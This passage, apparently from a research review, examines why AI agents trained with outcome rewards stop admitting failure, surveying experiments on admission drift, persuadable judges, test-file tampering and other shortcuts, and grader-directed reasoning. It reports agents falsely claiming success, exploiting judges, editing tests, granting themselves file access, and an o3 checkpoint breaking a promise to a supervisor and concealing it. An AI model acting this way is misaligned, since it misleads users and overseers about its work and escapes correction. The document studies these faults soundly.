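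The early steps of training do not seem to settle a model's habits. Feng and colleagues saved the complete state of a run at step 150 and continued it ten times, changing only the random sampling of later attempts. By step 300, the ten continuations admitted between 0.11 and 0.88 of their failures. This was the widest spread in eight such tests, half of which tracked a neutral phrase instead of admissions. The median standard deviation was 0.10. Across the original 20 runs, a model's rank at step 150 was also a very weak predictor of its rank at step 300.

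### Other habits that drift

Outcome-based training can change how often a model uses a polite phrase as much as it changes how often the model admits failure. Feng and colleagues inserted "Thanks for the question" into half of the solved fine-tuning examples and half of the failed ones, so the phrase was unrelated to success. The starting model used the phrase in 49% of its responses. After outcome-based training, the rate ranged from 0% to 90% across 20 runs.

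They then ended each prompt with either "Marker: A" or "Marker: B" and included the phrase in the fine-tuning examples only after marker A. As before, the reward did not depend on the phrase, yet all 20 models followed this rule perfectly at step 150 and 19 still did at step 300.

This complicates the simplest version of the chance explanation, because a habit can survive without reward if earlier training ties it firmly to a cue. Admissions may have been less stable than the marked phrase because their cue is failure, which the model has to notice for itself, while the cue for the marked phrase is printed in the prompt. The meaning of the words seems to matter little. When the researchers trained models to mark their failures with an irrelevant sentence, the rates ranged from 0.59 to 0.94 for a sentence about a copper kettle and from 0.10 to 0.91 for "Roses are red, violets are blue."

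Other groups have also found that unrewarded habits drift. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that rewarding only the final answer sets no limit on how far a model's written reasoning can move from ordinary language. In their experiments, copies of the same model trained on the same data developed different language quirks.

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* describes mathematics models that stopped putting their final answers in a box, a format that the default checker didn't require. Training with a checker that required the box removed this drift without lowering accuracy. Chance may not fully explain the drift, because in one model it appeared only when the reward also depended on length.

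A habit can also vary less than a skill from one training run to the next. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), accuracy varied by 7.7 percentage points across three training runs of a 35-billion-parameter model, but the model reasoned in Greek every time and at similar length. So we can't tell which habits will drift just from knowing that the reward doesn't cover them.

### Where an admission breaks down

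To admit a failure, a model has to check its answer, begin a report and complete it. In Countdown, the models almost always reached a point where they could begin a report, so the runs differed mainly in what the models wrote next.

Feng and colleagues cut failed attempts off at that point and had the models continue. Restarting with nothing added raised the average admission rate from 0.71 to 0.76. Adding a paragraph break, which had opened the failure reports in the fine-tuning examples, raised it to 0.83 and cut the standard deviation across runs to less than half its natural value. A message that the checker had rejected the answer gave no clear further benefit. Supplying the first two words of a report raised the rate by another 0.14.

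In this format, the models needed a paragraph break to start the report more than they needed evidence that they had failed. This fits a habit that depends on a formatting cue better than a learned reluctance to disclose failure. But the cue is artificial, since the models put a paragraph break there less than once in a thousand times on their own.

Two of the 7B models had almost stopped admitting failure. When given enough of the opening words of an admission, they completed it in 97% and 100% of cases. They could therefore still produce an admission, although such an opening leaves few other ways to finish the sentence. In a separate grid puzzle, the weak stage was checking answers, which the models seldom did until the researchers added examples of it to the training data.

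### Shielding the report from blame

Feng and colleagues examined 517 groups that contained both successes and failures. In all 517, failure reports received negative credit, as in the eight-attempt example. This follows from how GRPO calculates credit, and the same is true of false success claims, so the result doesn't show that training favours false claims over admissions of failure.

A better test is to exempt the words of the report from the penalty and see whether admissions rise. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, they rose by 0.19 on average, but larger follow-ups didn't confirm the effect. On Countdown, the average change was +0.052 in 15 pairs and +0.045 in 20 pairs. On the shortest-path task, it was −0.006 in 20 pairs. None of these follow-up results is distinguishable from zero. Removing the negative credit for failure altogether didn't detectably narrow the spread between runs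 either, and it lowered the solve rate by about six points.

Three runs are too few to judge a reward when the runs differ this much. *Why2Speak* (2026) had the same problem when it used a measure of behavioural dependence to compare a reward for accuracy with a reward for faithful reasoning. Under the accuracy reward, the measure was positive in two runs and negative in the third, and it varied more between runs than between the two rewards.

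The shielding results don't rule out the incentive view. The Countdown follow-ups are compatible with an increase of 0.15 or more, so a moderate effect is still possible. Shielding also protects only the report, so it can't prevent spillover from what the model learns earlier in the attempt.

### Penalizing drift on failed attempts

If failure reports drift because outcome rewards don't constrain them, keeping the model close to its starting version should help. Feng and colleagues did this with a method they call reference anchoring, which penalizes the model for departing from that version. They applied the penalty only to failed attempts in the correct format, so that the model could still change freely where it succeeded.

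| Setting | Spread with the penalty, relative to without | Average admission rate, without → with | Change in solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, Countdown | 47% | 0.63 → 0.68 | −6.0 points |
| 1.5B, shortest path | 30% | No clear change | −8.3 points |
| 7B, Countdown | 32% | 0.32 → 0.80 | +6.9 points |

The spread narrowed in every setting. At 1.5B, this was partly because the penalized models learned more slowly. By step 300, they had made about as much progress as the unpenalized models had by step 150, when the unpenalized models were also less spread out. Even compared with the unpenalized models at step 150, the penalty reduced the standard deviation by 36%.

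Applying the penalty to the closing words alone had no detectable effect. Applying it only to the failed reasoning before them worked about as well as the full version and reduced task performance about as much. The model learns to solve puzzles through that reasoning, so plausibly one can't keep it from changing without losing some performance. Sullivan and Koller prove a related result, that limiting how far a model's language can drift also limits the highest reward it can reach. Their proof doesn't establish how large the loss is in practice, and at 7B performance improved. *GUI-Libra* (2026) likewise found that a small penalty of this kind gave more consistent performance in agents that operate graphical interfaces. Without it, the agents got worse in evaluation even as their training reward rose.

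Anchoring may also make models' written reasoning less faithful. Feng and colleagues cite a preliminary investigation by Golechha, Black and Bloom in which such penalties had this effect in coding environments with exploitable rewards.

The timing of the penalty also matters. After 150 steps of training with the penalty, models that kept it later diverged about half as much as models that had it removed. Introducing the penalty only after 150 steps of ordinary training had no established benefit.

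The penalty can only preserve a model's existing habit of admitting failure. Rewarding admissions directly can strengthen or restore the habit, as long as the model still admits failure occasionally. In coding experiments, rewarding accurate failure reports didn't bring them back once the models had stopped producing them. GRPO can reinforce only behavior that appears in the attempts, so if none of the eight contains an admission, no admission can receive a positive advantage, however large the reward.

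### How much of the incentive view survives

The 20 runs at 1.5B parameters contradict the strong claim that rewarding only success reliably makes models stop admitting failure. They don't bear on the argument about persistence or cover graders that read the message and can be misled by it. When a false claim competes with honesty for reward, as in the experiments in *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), the size of the rewards largely determines which prevails.

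The 7B results are harder to square with pure chance. Without the penalty, the 19 models admitted 0.32 of their failures on average, and the highest rate was 0.770. With it, the average was 0.80, which Feng and colleagues attribute mainly to preserving the starting model's behaviour. If the drift were random, some of the 19 should have ended above that level. A change of wording explains part of the gap, since a broader detector gives averages of 0.52 without the penalty and 0.84 with it, but a difference of 0.32 remains. The incentive may have lowered admissions at 7B, or the models may have been losing a habit they had only recently learned, and the experiments don't separate the two.

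After longer training, admission rates still varied widely across 7B runs but were low in the 1.5B runs. Feng and colleagues continued three of the 1.5B runs to step 600, and their admission rates fell to 0.039, 0.000 and 0.000, or to between 0.10 and 0.22 with the broadest detector. Five 7B runs still ranged from 0.000 to 0.918 at step 600. Three runs of OLMo, a different 7B model, ended at 0.873, 0.000 and 0.555 after 1,200 steps.

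These are very few runs, but they suggest how both views could be partly right, a possibility Feng and colleagues raise themselves. Admissions of failure may become rarer in many runs, but at different speeds. If so, the models' admission rates would look scattered at step 300 partly because some had fallen sooner than others.

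## The view that training teaches models to satisfy the grader

Feng and colleagues' checker ignored the model's report, but a language model used as the grader may reward the report itself. On the grader view, training strengthens whatever the grader accepts, including a persuasive claim or an undetected workaround. Some researchers also argue that models come to act on beliefs about the grader, so that whether they report honestly depends on whether they think honesty or completion earns the reward. This second claim needs separate evidence, because a model can learn a phrase that earns reward without representing a grader.

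### How judges rate failed attempts

Agents falsely claim success often enough that a judge would see many such claims. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents operate simulated payment, music and shopping apps, an agent can finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. Advani found that agents wrote "success" in 75.8% of the failed attempts that ended with one of these signals. The rate ranged from 67% to 89% across four models, all from 2024 or earlier. The 75.8% figure excludes attempts that ended without a signal and two agent designs that always write "success". Among the customer-service agents, which used newer models, the share of failures with a false success claim ranged from 13% (GPT-5.2) to 79% (Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview).

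Model judges were bad at catching these false claims. When shown a real success and a false one from the customer-service attempts, the best combination of judge and prompt picked out the false one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Showing the judges the full task specification didn't improve that best result. Four of the five judges did slightly better when Advani removed the agent's closing message.

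How a judge rates a false claim of success against an admission of failure matters more for training. Both attempts have failed, so neither deserves a higher score for the result. Yet the judges rated the attempt with the false claim as more likely to be complete in roughly 70% to 82% of such pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt. They were right that the candid agents had failed, but those agents scored lower because their messages made the failure easy to see.

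The evidence about confident closing messages comes only from customer service. AppWorld agents write no closing message, and the judges there saw only a list of the agent's actions. These judges still did barely better than chance at telling false successes from admitted failures. Advani found that they treated longer and more complicated sequences of actions as a sign of success. A reward from such a judge would encourage agents to take more actions, whether or not those actions helped.

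### How a persuadable judge pays for the claim

Suppose the task with the missing database password is infeasible, and the model fails all eight attempts, falsely claiming success in four and admitting failure in the other four. A checker gives all eight a 0, so the task has no effect on the model. A judge might instead give each false claim 0.7 and each admission 0.4. The average is then 0.55 and the standard deviation 0.15, so GRPO gives each false claim an advantage of +1 and each admission −1.

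Scores of 0.56 and 0.54 would produce the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A real judge's scores also vary for other reasons, which dilutes the effect, but even a slight preference for claims of success can matter if it is consistent. Each infeasible task would then push the agent towards claiming success.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested something close to this view. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using a judge that scored answers against written criteria, and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer contained self-praise. As training went on, the total score kept rising while the score excluding the bonus stalled or fell. On HealthBench, a set of healthcare questions, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training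 without the bonus, and 36.1 after training with it.

Self-praise took about 480 steps to take hold on an instruction-following task, compared with 116 for particular words that earned a bonus. Wang and colleagues suggest that a rewarded habit spreads more slowly if it seldom accompanies good answers early in training, as was true of self-praise. Claims of success usually accompany actual success, so if the same pattern holds for agents, they should learn fairly quickly to exploit a judge's bias toward such claims.

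The researchers built that weakness into the judge, but training can also teach models to exploit unintended ones. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes replacing an exact checker for school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge. Although the judge was given the correct answers, the scores it gave rose sharply while the model's real accuracy peaked early. The model had started adding brackets and HTML tags that wrongly raised its scores.

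A weakness in the judge can go unexploited if the model never produces what the judge wrongly accepts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics against seven judges, some of which often accepted a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. For each such pattern, they multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of the main runs in which the model learned to exploit the judge, the pattern with the highest product took over first. But the model almost never wrote these patterns on its own, so the researchers had to plant them in its fine-tuning data. Without the planted examples, the model didn't exploit the judge within 300 steps.

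Some agents already make false success claims without anyone planting the behavior. In the main runs, the weakest pattern that took over was expected to produce only about two accepted answers in every 256 at the start. An agent would exceed that rate if it falsely claimed success in one attempt in ten and the judge accepted one in ten of those claims. The rate comes from a small model solving short problems, so it's only a rough guide for agents, but it suggests that a judge could catch 90% of false claims and still train an agent to make more of them.

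Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems. Few genuine attempts pass on these problems, so an accepted exploit gets about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on an easy one. If false claims can persuade the judge, they should therefore get the largest advantage on tasks the agent usually fails, where users most need an accurate report.

### Shortcuts in coding environments

A checker that runs code can also accept work from an agent that took a shortcut. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training coding agents on real software projects and lists the shortcuts seen before defences were added. Agents consulted the project's recorded history, which could give away the repair, at rates of 4.6% to 20.5%. They edited test files at rates of 2.4% to 19.4%, and downloaded the reference repair at a rate of 1.9%. The defences included hiding the history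 while the agent worked, restricting network access and undoing any edits to the tests.

These rates show that agents find workarounds in realistic training environments often enough for the reward to strengthen them. The grader explanation predicts that workarounds will become more common during training when the checker is unprotected, but the rates don't show whether this happened.

Some faults in the checkers gave the agent nothing to exploit. In about 2.5% of inspected tasks, the checker applied the reference repair itself, so the result didn't depend on the agent's work. When every attempt passes for this reason, the agent learns nothing from the fault.

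Even if training made a shortcut more common, the agent might have learned only that a certain sequence of commands tends to pass. To show that it was trying to satisfy a grader, researchers would have to change what it believed the grader wanted and see whether its behaviour changed to match.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) is a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety group. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that the model represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Such a model is hard to recognise in ordinary use because, if the grader rewards what the developers want, it behaves the same way as a model that simply does what they want.

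To separate the two, the researchers fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, academic papers and internal memos. The documents described, for example, a grader that favours double quotation marks in code and users who prefer single ones. A second copy of the model was trained on documents with the preferences swapped. None of the documents showed a model acting on these preferences, so the fine-tuned models had no examples of such behaviour to imitate.

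Putting the same information in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. The researchers also needed the grader to disagree with someone. In early trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that the others shared it. A model that switched to double quotation marks might then have been trying to please the user. With the two parties in conflict, the measure is

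$$\text{grader gap} = R_{\text{grader wants } f} - R_{\text{grader wants the opposite}}$$

where $R$ is how often the model shows feature $f$, and the other party always wants the reverse of what the grader wants. If a model uses double quotation marks in 80% of programs when the grader wants them and in 30% when the grader wants single ones, the gap is 50 percentage points.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, one each to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it made the user-pleasing version look slightly more inclined to please the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that version and to the original model's existing tendency to favour the grader. Comparing two stages of one model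 is therefore safer than relying on a single reading.

They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved states, from the reinforcement learning that built o3's capabilities, before any safety training. The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The gaps between other pairs, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to everything in the documents. The growth was clear on some tests and uncertain on others, including one of ordinary programming exercises.

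### The promise test

Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested a conflict between honesty and task completion. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Both sets described situations in which a constraint blocks a task, and stated whether the agent is rewarded for secretly breaking the constraint or for admitting failure.

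In the test, an agent must promise a supervisor not to use a particular file-editing tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish its coding task. It can break the promise or leave the task undone.

| o3 checkpoint | Promise broken when the grader rewards completion | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

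In one transcript that the researchers picked out, the late checkpoint recalls that leadership treats broken commitments as failures, reasons that its work usually gets graded on passing tests, and decides to go ahead. Its reasoning includes "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor." It then makes the promise, uses the tool and doesn't tell the user. This sequence is much stronger evidence of knowing dishonesty than a false closing message alone.

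As training progressed, o3's honesty came to depend more on its beliefs about the grader, but the test doesn't show that o3 became more dishonest. Before the fine-tuning on documents, the early checkpoint already broke the promise well over 40% of the time, and both sets of documents made it do so less often. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made both copies more honest. That can't easily explain the difference between the copies, since both sets of documents discuss honesty.

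The late checkpoint started with a broken-promise rate already near 87%. Documents about a grader that rewards completion hardly changed that rate, while documents about a grader that rewards honesty nearly eliminated the broken promises. This would make sense if the late checkpoint already assumed that graders reward completion. Outcome-based training would encourage that assumption, but the experiment doesn't establish where it came from.

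A second test, in which the agent faces penalties unless it falsifies regulatory reports, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one late. But all the evidence that the gap grows comes from a single training run of a model that OpenAI has since replaced. The tasks were short, the researchers chose them to create this conflict, and the checkpoints had no safety training, so the 87% isn't an estimate of how often the released o3 broke promises. The researchers also had to adjust the fine-tuning recipe extensively to get reliable results, so a small gap in another model could mean that the documents hadn't worked.

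### Where concern for the grader comes from

If rewarding workarounds teaches models to satisfy the grader, training a model with an exploitable checker should widen the gap. Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained two models this way on coding tasks, and both had learned to pass by altering the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured the gap as how far each model's choice between two ways of building a Python list followed the grader's supposed preference. On average, it rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

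The invented documents never mentioned tampering with tests, so the change in gpt-oss-120b went beyond the trick it had learned. But the experiment compared the trained models only with the original models. A copy trained on the same tasks with a secure checker might also have become more sensitive to the grader, and without such a copy we can't separate the effect of rewarded cheating from the effect of more reinforcement learning.

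Some evidence suggests that models can learn to think about the grader without being rewarded for cheating. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, examined how often o3 reasoned about oversight or scoring that lay outside its assigned task. Such reasoning became more common over part of the capabilities training, even on tests where the total length of the model's reasoning hardly changed. Yet successful reward hacking remained very rare across the training environments. A model may do better at legitimate work if it considers what hidden tests might check.

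Later alignment training didn't reliably remove this reasoning. On an impossible coding task that tests whether an agent falsely claims to have finished, the reasoning appeared in 62.1% of samples before that training and 58.3% in the released model. On the test about falsifying reports, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had adopted better motives on that test or had stopped writing down its reasoning about the grader.

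Reasoning about graders doesn't always lead to cheating. In some of OpenAI's examples, the model follows an instruction because it thinks a monitor would catch it if it didn't. A model can also try to satisfy the grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues tested two o3 checkpoints on prompts designed to bring out reward-seeking. The checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts but wrote about the grader in only 30% to 32%.

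*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for METR and Redwood, found that the agents that attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed mainly interested in how their test was scored. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, but the investigation didn't cover how training had produced their behaviour, so it is only suggestive evidence that training teaches models to satisfy the grader.

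### What a perfect checker would leave unchanged

One reply is that developers should build better graders. If training reinforces false claims because judges believe them, and workarounds because tests miss them, then a grader that always caught both should stop them.

Independent checks may well reduce false claims of success. In one area of Advani's customer-service data, the simulated customer could verify whether a problem was fixed, and only 3% of failures involved such claims. In the two areas where it couldn't, the figure was 45% to 48%. The areas also differed in other ways, and the agents had already been trained, so the comparison only suggests that verification helps and doesn't test its effect during training.

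A judge that is more accurate on average can still be easier to exploit. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge fine-tuned for checking answers with the model it was built from. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate (97.9% against 93.3%), but models learned to exploit it in all three runs on hard problems, compared with one of three for the original model. The fine-tuned judge was much more likely to accept the particular strings that the models had learned to write.

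Now suppose developers do have a perfect checker of results. Workarounds and false claims are no longer rewarded, but an honest report that the password is missing still gets no reward either. Feng and colleagues' Countdown puzzles had an exact checker, and admissions of failure still varied widely from run to run.

Even a perfect checker leaves the agent with an incentive to keep going. Du and colleagues trained one agent with their defences in place, and its average turns per attempt rose from 46.6 to 83.1. On 500 test tasks, the share it solved rose from 63.8% to 68.6%. The share on which it used up its budget repeating itself without progress rose from 1.6% to 5.4%, while the share on which it made no edit fell from 1.6% to 0.8%. One would expect this from a reward that gives no credit for stopping, but the result comes from a single run, and Du and colleagues inferred the wasted effort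 from repeated actions.

For training to encourage honesty, the grader would have to compare the agent's report with what happened and reward accurate reports. Even that might not be enough if the model is reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the o3 experiments, points out that a model trained with a perfect grader could still behave badly where no grading takes place.

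## The view that the cause lies in prompts, tools and earlier training

An agent's reluctance to admit failure may have causes other than outcome-based training, which every explanation so far has focused on. Its prompt may not include instructions for tasks that can't be finished, and a broken tool may give no sign that it is broken. The agent may also have picked up its habits from human text or earlier stages of training, or it may not notice that it has failed.

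### No instructions for failure

Developers often build agents on a framework, a software package that supplies the prompt and connects the model to its tools. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) examined the prompts of nine widely used frameworks. None of the prompts tells the model how to respond if a tool fails or its output can't be used.

To see what models do in that situation, they wrote 1,024 questions about fictional company systems, such as the balance of an account or the stock of a product. The model must call a tool to find the answer, and the tool always returns something useless, so the only honest response is to say that the lookup failed. For a quarter of the questions, the tool returns an explicit error. For the rest, it returns a success code, but the value is missing, redacted, corrupted, out of date or cut off.

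Most of the tests used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to base its answer on what the tool returned. On the 688 questions that fell within the tool's stated purpose, 14.1% of responses were dishonest by the researchers' definition. Nearly all of these presented a value that the tool's output couldn't support. A few declined to answer but gave a false reason, such as not having access to account balances. No responses were dishonest after an explicit error, but 45.3% were when the tool returned a success code and a redacted value.

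Some of those responses would not have fooled anyone, because the definition also covers reporting an unreadable string as the account balance. But the zero is hard to explain by incentives, since a model that had learned to avoid admitting failure should have done so after explicit errors too. However, these were single lookups, so the model had not already put in the effort that a long coding task requires.

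Sethi and colleagues then required the model to write a status line before each answer, marking the retrieval as OK or FAILED. This cut dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.87%. Responses improved on 92 of the 688 questions and got worse on one. When the model was told to verify the tool's output but given no failure status to report, the rate was 4.5% or 6.5%, depending on the wording. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model mainly needed a permitted alternative to answering. That may be right, but the added text also lists what counts as a failure, including null results, redacted placeholders and unreadable text. Some of the improvement may come from this list, which closely matches the faults in the benchmark.

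The same addition worked with prompts from real frameworks. With CrewAI's prompt, for example, it reduced dishonest responses from 28.3% to 6.1% on questions from eight domains that the researchers had held back.

### Data that looks complete

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave agents longer jobs and made a tool fail partway through. Their 30 tasks involved real files, databases and a local web server, and each could still be solved another way after the failure. They tested four agents, based on DeepSeek-V4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two sizes of Llama 3.1, in 2,100 runs in total, using nine types of fault.

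The agents reached the right answer in 45.6% of runs. In another 17.3% they fabricated, meaning they stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. Kaynar and colleagues class the remaining 37.1% as honest failures, but this includes runs that ended with no result or no answer, so in some of them the agent failed without admitting it.

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | "Honest failure" |
|---|---|---|---|
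| The tool returns only part of the data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| The tool returns malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| The server demands a login | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| The operating system refuses access | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one case, an agent received half of the rows, added them up correctly, and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. To confirm that the content of the tool's response mattered, the researchers varied only that content and kept the tool and the point of failure fixed. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial data, and in 16.0% when it returned an explicit denial.

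Kaynar and colleagues call the underlying problem silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts bad data as valid the first time it sees it. When the data was partial or malformed, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried it at most once, so fabrication doesn't look like a last resort after repeated failures. That comparison is somewhat lopsided, though, because partial data never looks like a failed call, so many partial-data runs fall into the low-retry group.

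The type of fault explained 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the choice of model explained 3.8%, so neither helps much in predicting a single run. Fabrication rates ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for the smaller Llama.

Outcome rewards may even discourage this kind of error. A checker would give the $32,000 answer a 0, while an agent that noticed the missing rows and found them elsewhere would get a 1. Training on such tasks should therefore teach agents to check their data when there is another way to get the answer, but when there isn't, they get no reward for noticing the gap.

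The environment can also determine whether an agent uses a workaround. Kaynar and colleagues normally prevented agents from changing file permissions. When they lifted this restriction on 24 tasks, DeepSeek-V4's success rate after being denied access rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while the smaller Llama's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. The researchers count these successes as recovery, but an agent that gives itself access to a locked file on a company's computer may well be doing something nobody approved.

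### False claims after a visible error

A missing error signal can't explain the results of Zhu and colleagues, because all the models they tested could see that the tool had failed. They ran six models on 100 tasks under three sets of instructions, collected two responses for each combination, and had people label all 3,600. The tasks covered missing attachments, crashed programs, refused permissions, unavailable pages and outdated data.

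The false success claims came mostly from two of the five kinds of request. In the first three models tested, the rate was 85.0% when the user insisted on a choice between fixed answers, and close to zero when the user applied no pressure, said the matter was urgent or mentioned an expected answer. The average over all five kinds was 28.5%, so the rate must have been around half when the user asked the model to conceal the failure. Each kind of request came with different tasks, so the wording may not account for the whole difference. Still, the result agrees with Sethi and colleagues' finding that models usually report a failure they can see, unless something in the request pushes them not to.

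Zhu and colleagues also tried a more structured instruction than the transparency reminder, which required the model to fill in fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action. False success claims fell to 0.8%, and the share of responses annotators judged useful rose from 74.9% to 98.8%. The researchers changed the wording and the format together, so they can't tell which helped.

The table compares the effect of instructions in the three studies. They measured different things, so the columns are more comparable than the rows.

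| Study and measure | Ordinary prompt | General instruction to verify or be honest | Required status line or form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sethi and colleagues, dishonest responses | 14.1% | 6.5% | 0.9% |
| Zhu and colleagues, false success claims | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Kaynar and colleagues, fabrication after any fault | 17.3% | 13.7% | Not tested |
| Kaynar and colleagues, fabrication after partial data | 38% | 40% | Not tested |

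As the last row shows, telling an agent to be honest doesn't help if it mistakenly thinks it has all the sales data. The status line worked in Sethi and colleagues' tests because the model could see the fault in the output, but half a table of sales can look complete. Sethi and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues tested only broken tools, so we don't know how often these instructions would make a model report failure when its tool had worked.

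### Improvised human behaviour

OpenAI's o3 sometimes told users that it had spent a weekend or an afternoon reading documents, when it had taken less than a minute. Some commentators argued online that this was improvised role-play and not a lie. A person given the same job might truthfully say the same thing. It is hard to see how a reward could have taught o3 to say it, since nobody would believe the claim and users have no reason to be happier with an answer because it took a weekend.

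Language models first learn to continue human text. A chat is also a text to continue, and one of its characters is called the assistant. Later training settles some facts about this character but leaves many open, and the model fills the gaps with what people tend to say. People often use a laptop to check a calculation, so the laptop that o3 described to Transluce may have come from human text.

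Other commentators replied that they would expect these claims from a model that had learned to exploit graders that read its answers, since such a grader might give a higher score to a story about hard work. A claim that is pointless in one conversation could still have this origin, because a habit rewarded in training can carry over to situations where it earns nothing. Proponents of the role-play explanation accept that o3 might gain something if a user believed its claims about laptops or phone calls. One of them also guessed that a large increase in outcome-based training had disrupted what o3 had learned earlier about being an assistant. In that case the training would still be a cause, though not by rewarding the claims themselves.

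Transluce listed several possible causes that all language models share. Pretrained models make things up. Training on human ratings can encourage a model to agree with the user, or to claim work that the raters can't check. A model that had a code tool in training may act as if it still has one when it doesn't. But these causes also apply to OpenAI's GPT-series models, so they can't explain why the o-series models falsely claimed to have run code more often than the GPT series did.

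### Example answers and human ratings

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on example responses. If every example contains an answer, the model might learn to give an answer even when it doesn't know one. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested this idea against two others. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on a mix of facts the models already knew and new ones. As the models learned the new facts, their accuracy on other facts they had known fell by about 15 percentage points. When the researchers left out the new facts, accuracy held steady.

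Kaplan and colleagues then varied the names in the new facts. Invented names that resembled real places made the models forget facts about real places. Random strings of characters caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. A habit of always answering should have done similar harm in both cases, so they conclude that interference between similar facts is the main cause. However, they measured only whether the models lost knowledge, so fine-tuning could still make models less willing to say "I don't know".

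The next stage often uses human ratings. *The Polite Liar* is an essay-length version of a common argument about this stage.

According to *The Polite Liar* (2025), raters who compare two responses tend to mark down refusals and admissions of uncertainty, so a model trained on their choices learns to sound sure. Because these ratings are also a reward, the argument is close to the grader explanation, except that the grader is a person and the model may already have learned to sound sure before outcome-based training begins.

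Human ratings, which researchers often blame for sycophancy, can strengthen or weaken it but usually don't create it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give in to the user without new evidence. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tracked it through 741 saved versions of 30 open models, from early pretraining to release. They inserted a moral verdict into the conversation as if the model had given it, then measured how much more often the model abandoned the verdict when the user disagreed than when the user made a neutral remark. Most of the models already gave in before post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. In OLMo-3 7B, this difference rose from 0.24 to 0.59 soon after instructions entered the pretraining data. Post-training then increased sycophancy in some models and reduced it in others, typically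 by about 0.11.

Other faults grow during post-training, but much of the growth comes before outcome rewards are applied. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) traces how models come to depart from their assigned task without saying so. In one controlled training run, fine-tuning on examples raised the rate of this fault by 8.7 percentage points. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses, raised it by another 11.5. Outcome-based reinforcement learning didn't remove the fault in any of the model families tested.

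In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models on about 22,000 factual questions before and after post-training. Before post-training, each model gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers to which it assigned a probability of at least 95%. Afterwards, each gave between 560 and 2,061. Warnings in the prompt and other fixes that left the model unchanged removed at most about 8% of these errors. Prompts that work well for getting agents to report a broken tool may therefore do little about false beliefs.

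None of these studies counted admissions of failure. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer. It found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models claimed to have completed a review in 48.4% of the runs in which they had left it incomplete. The paper argues that pressure to appear finished exists throughout post-training, so a narrow correction is unlikely to solve the problem. But it tested released models, so its results can't show how much each training stage contributed.

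### Whether the agent knows it has failed

Agents may fabricate some results because they haven't noticed a failure, not because they are hiding one. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, stopping the agents from writing out their reasoning raised fabrication from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers stayed the same. Reasoning seems to give an agent a chance to notice that its data is incomplete. Transluce suggested a related problem with o3, which had no access to its reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation. When a user asked how it had reached a result, the model may have had to invent an explanation.

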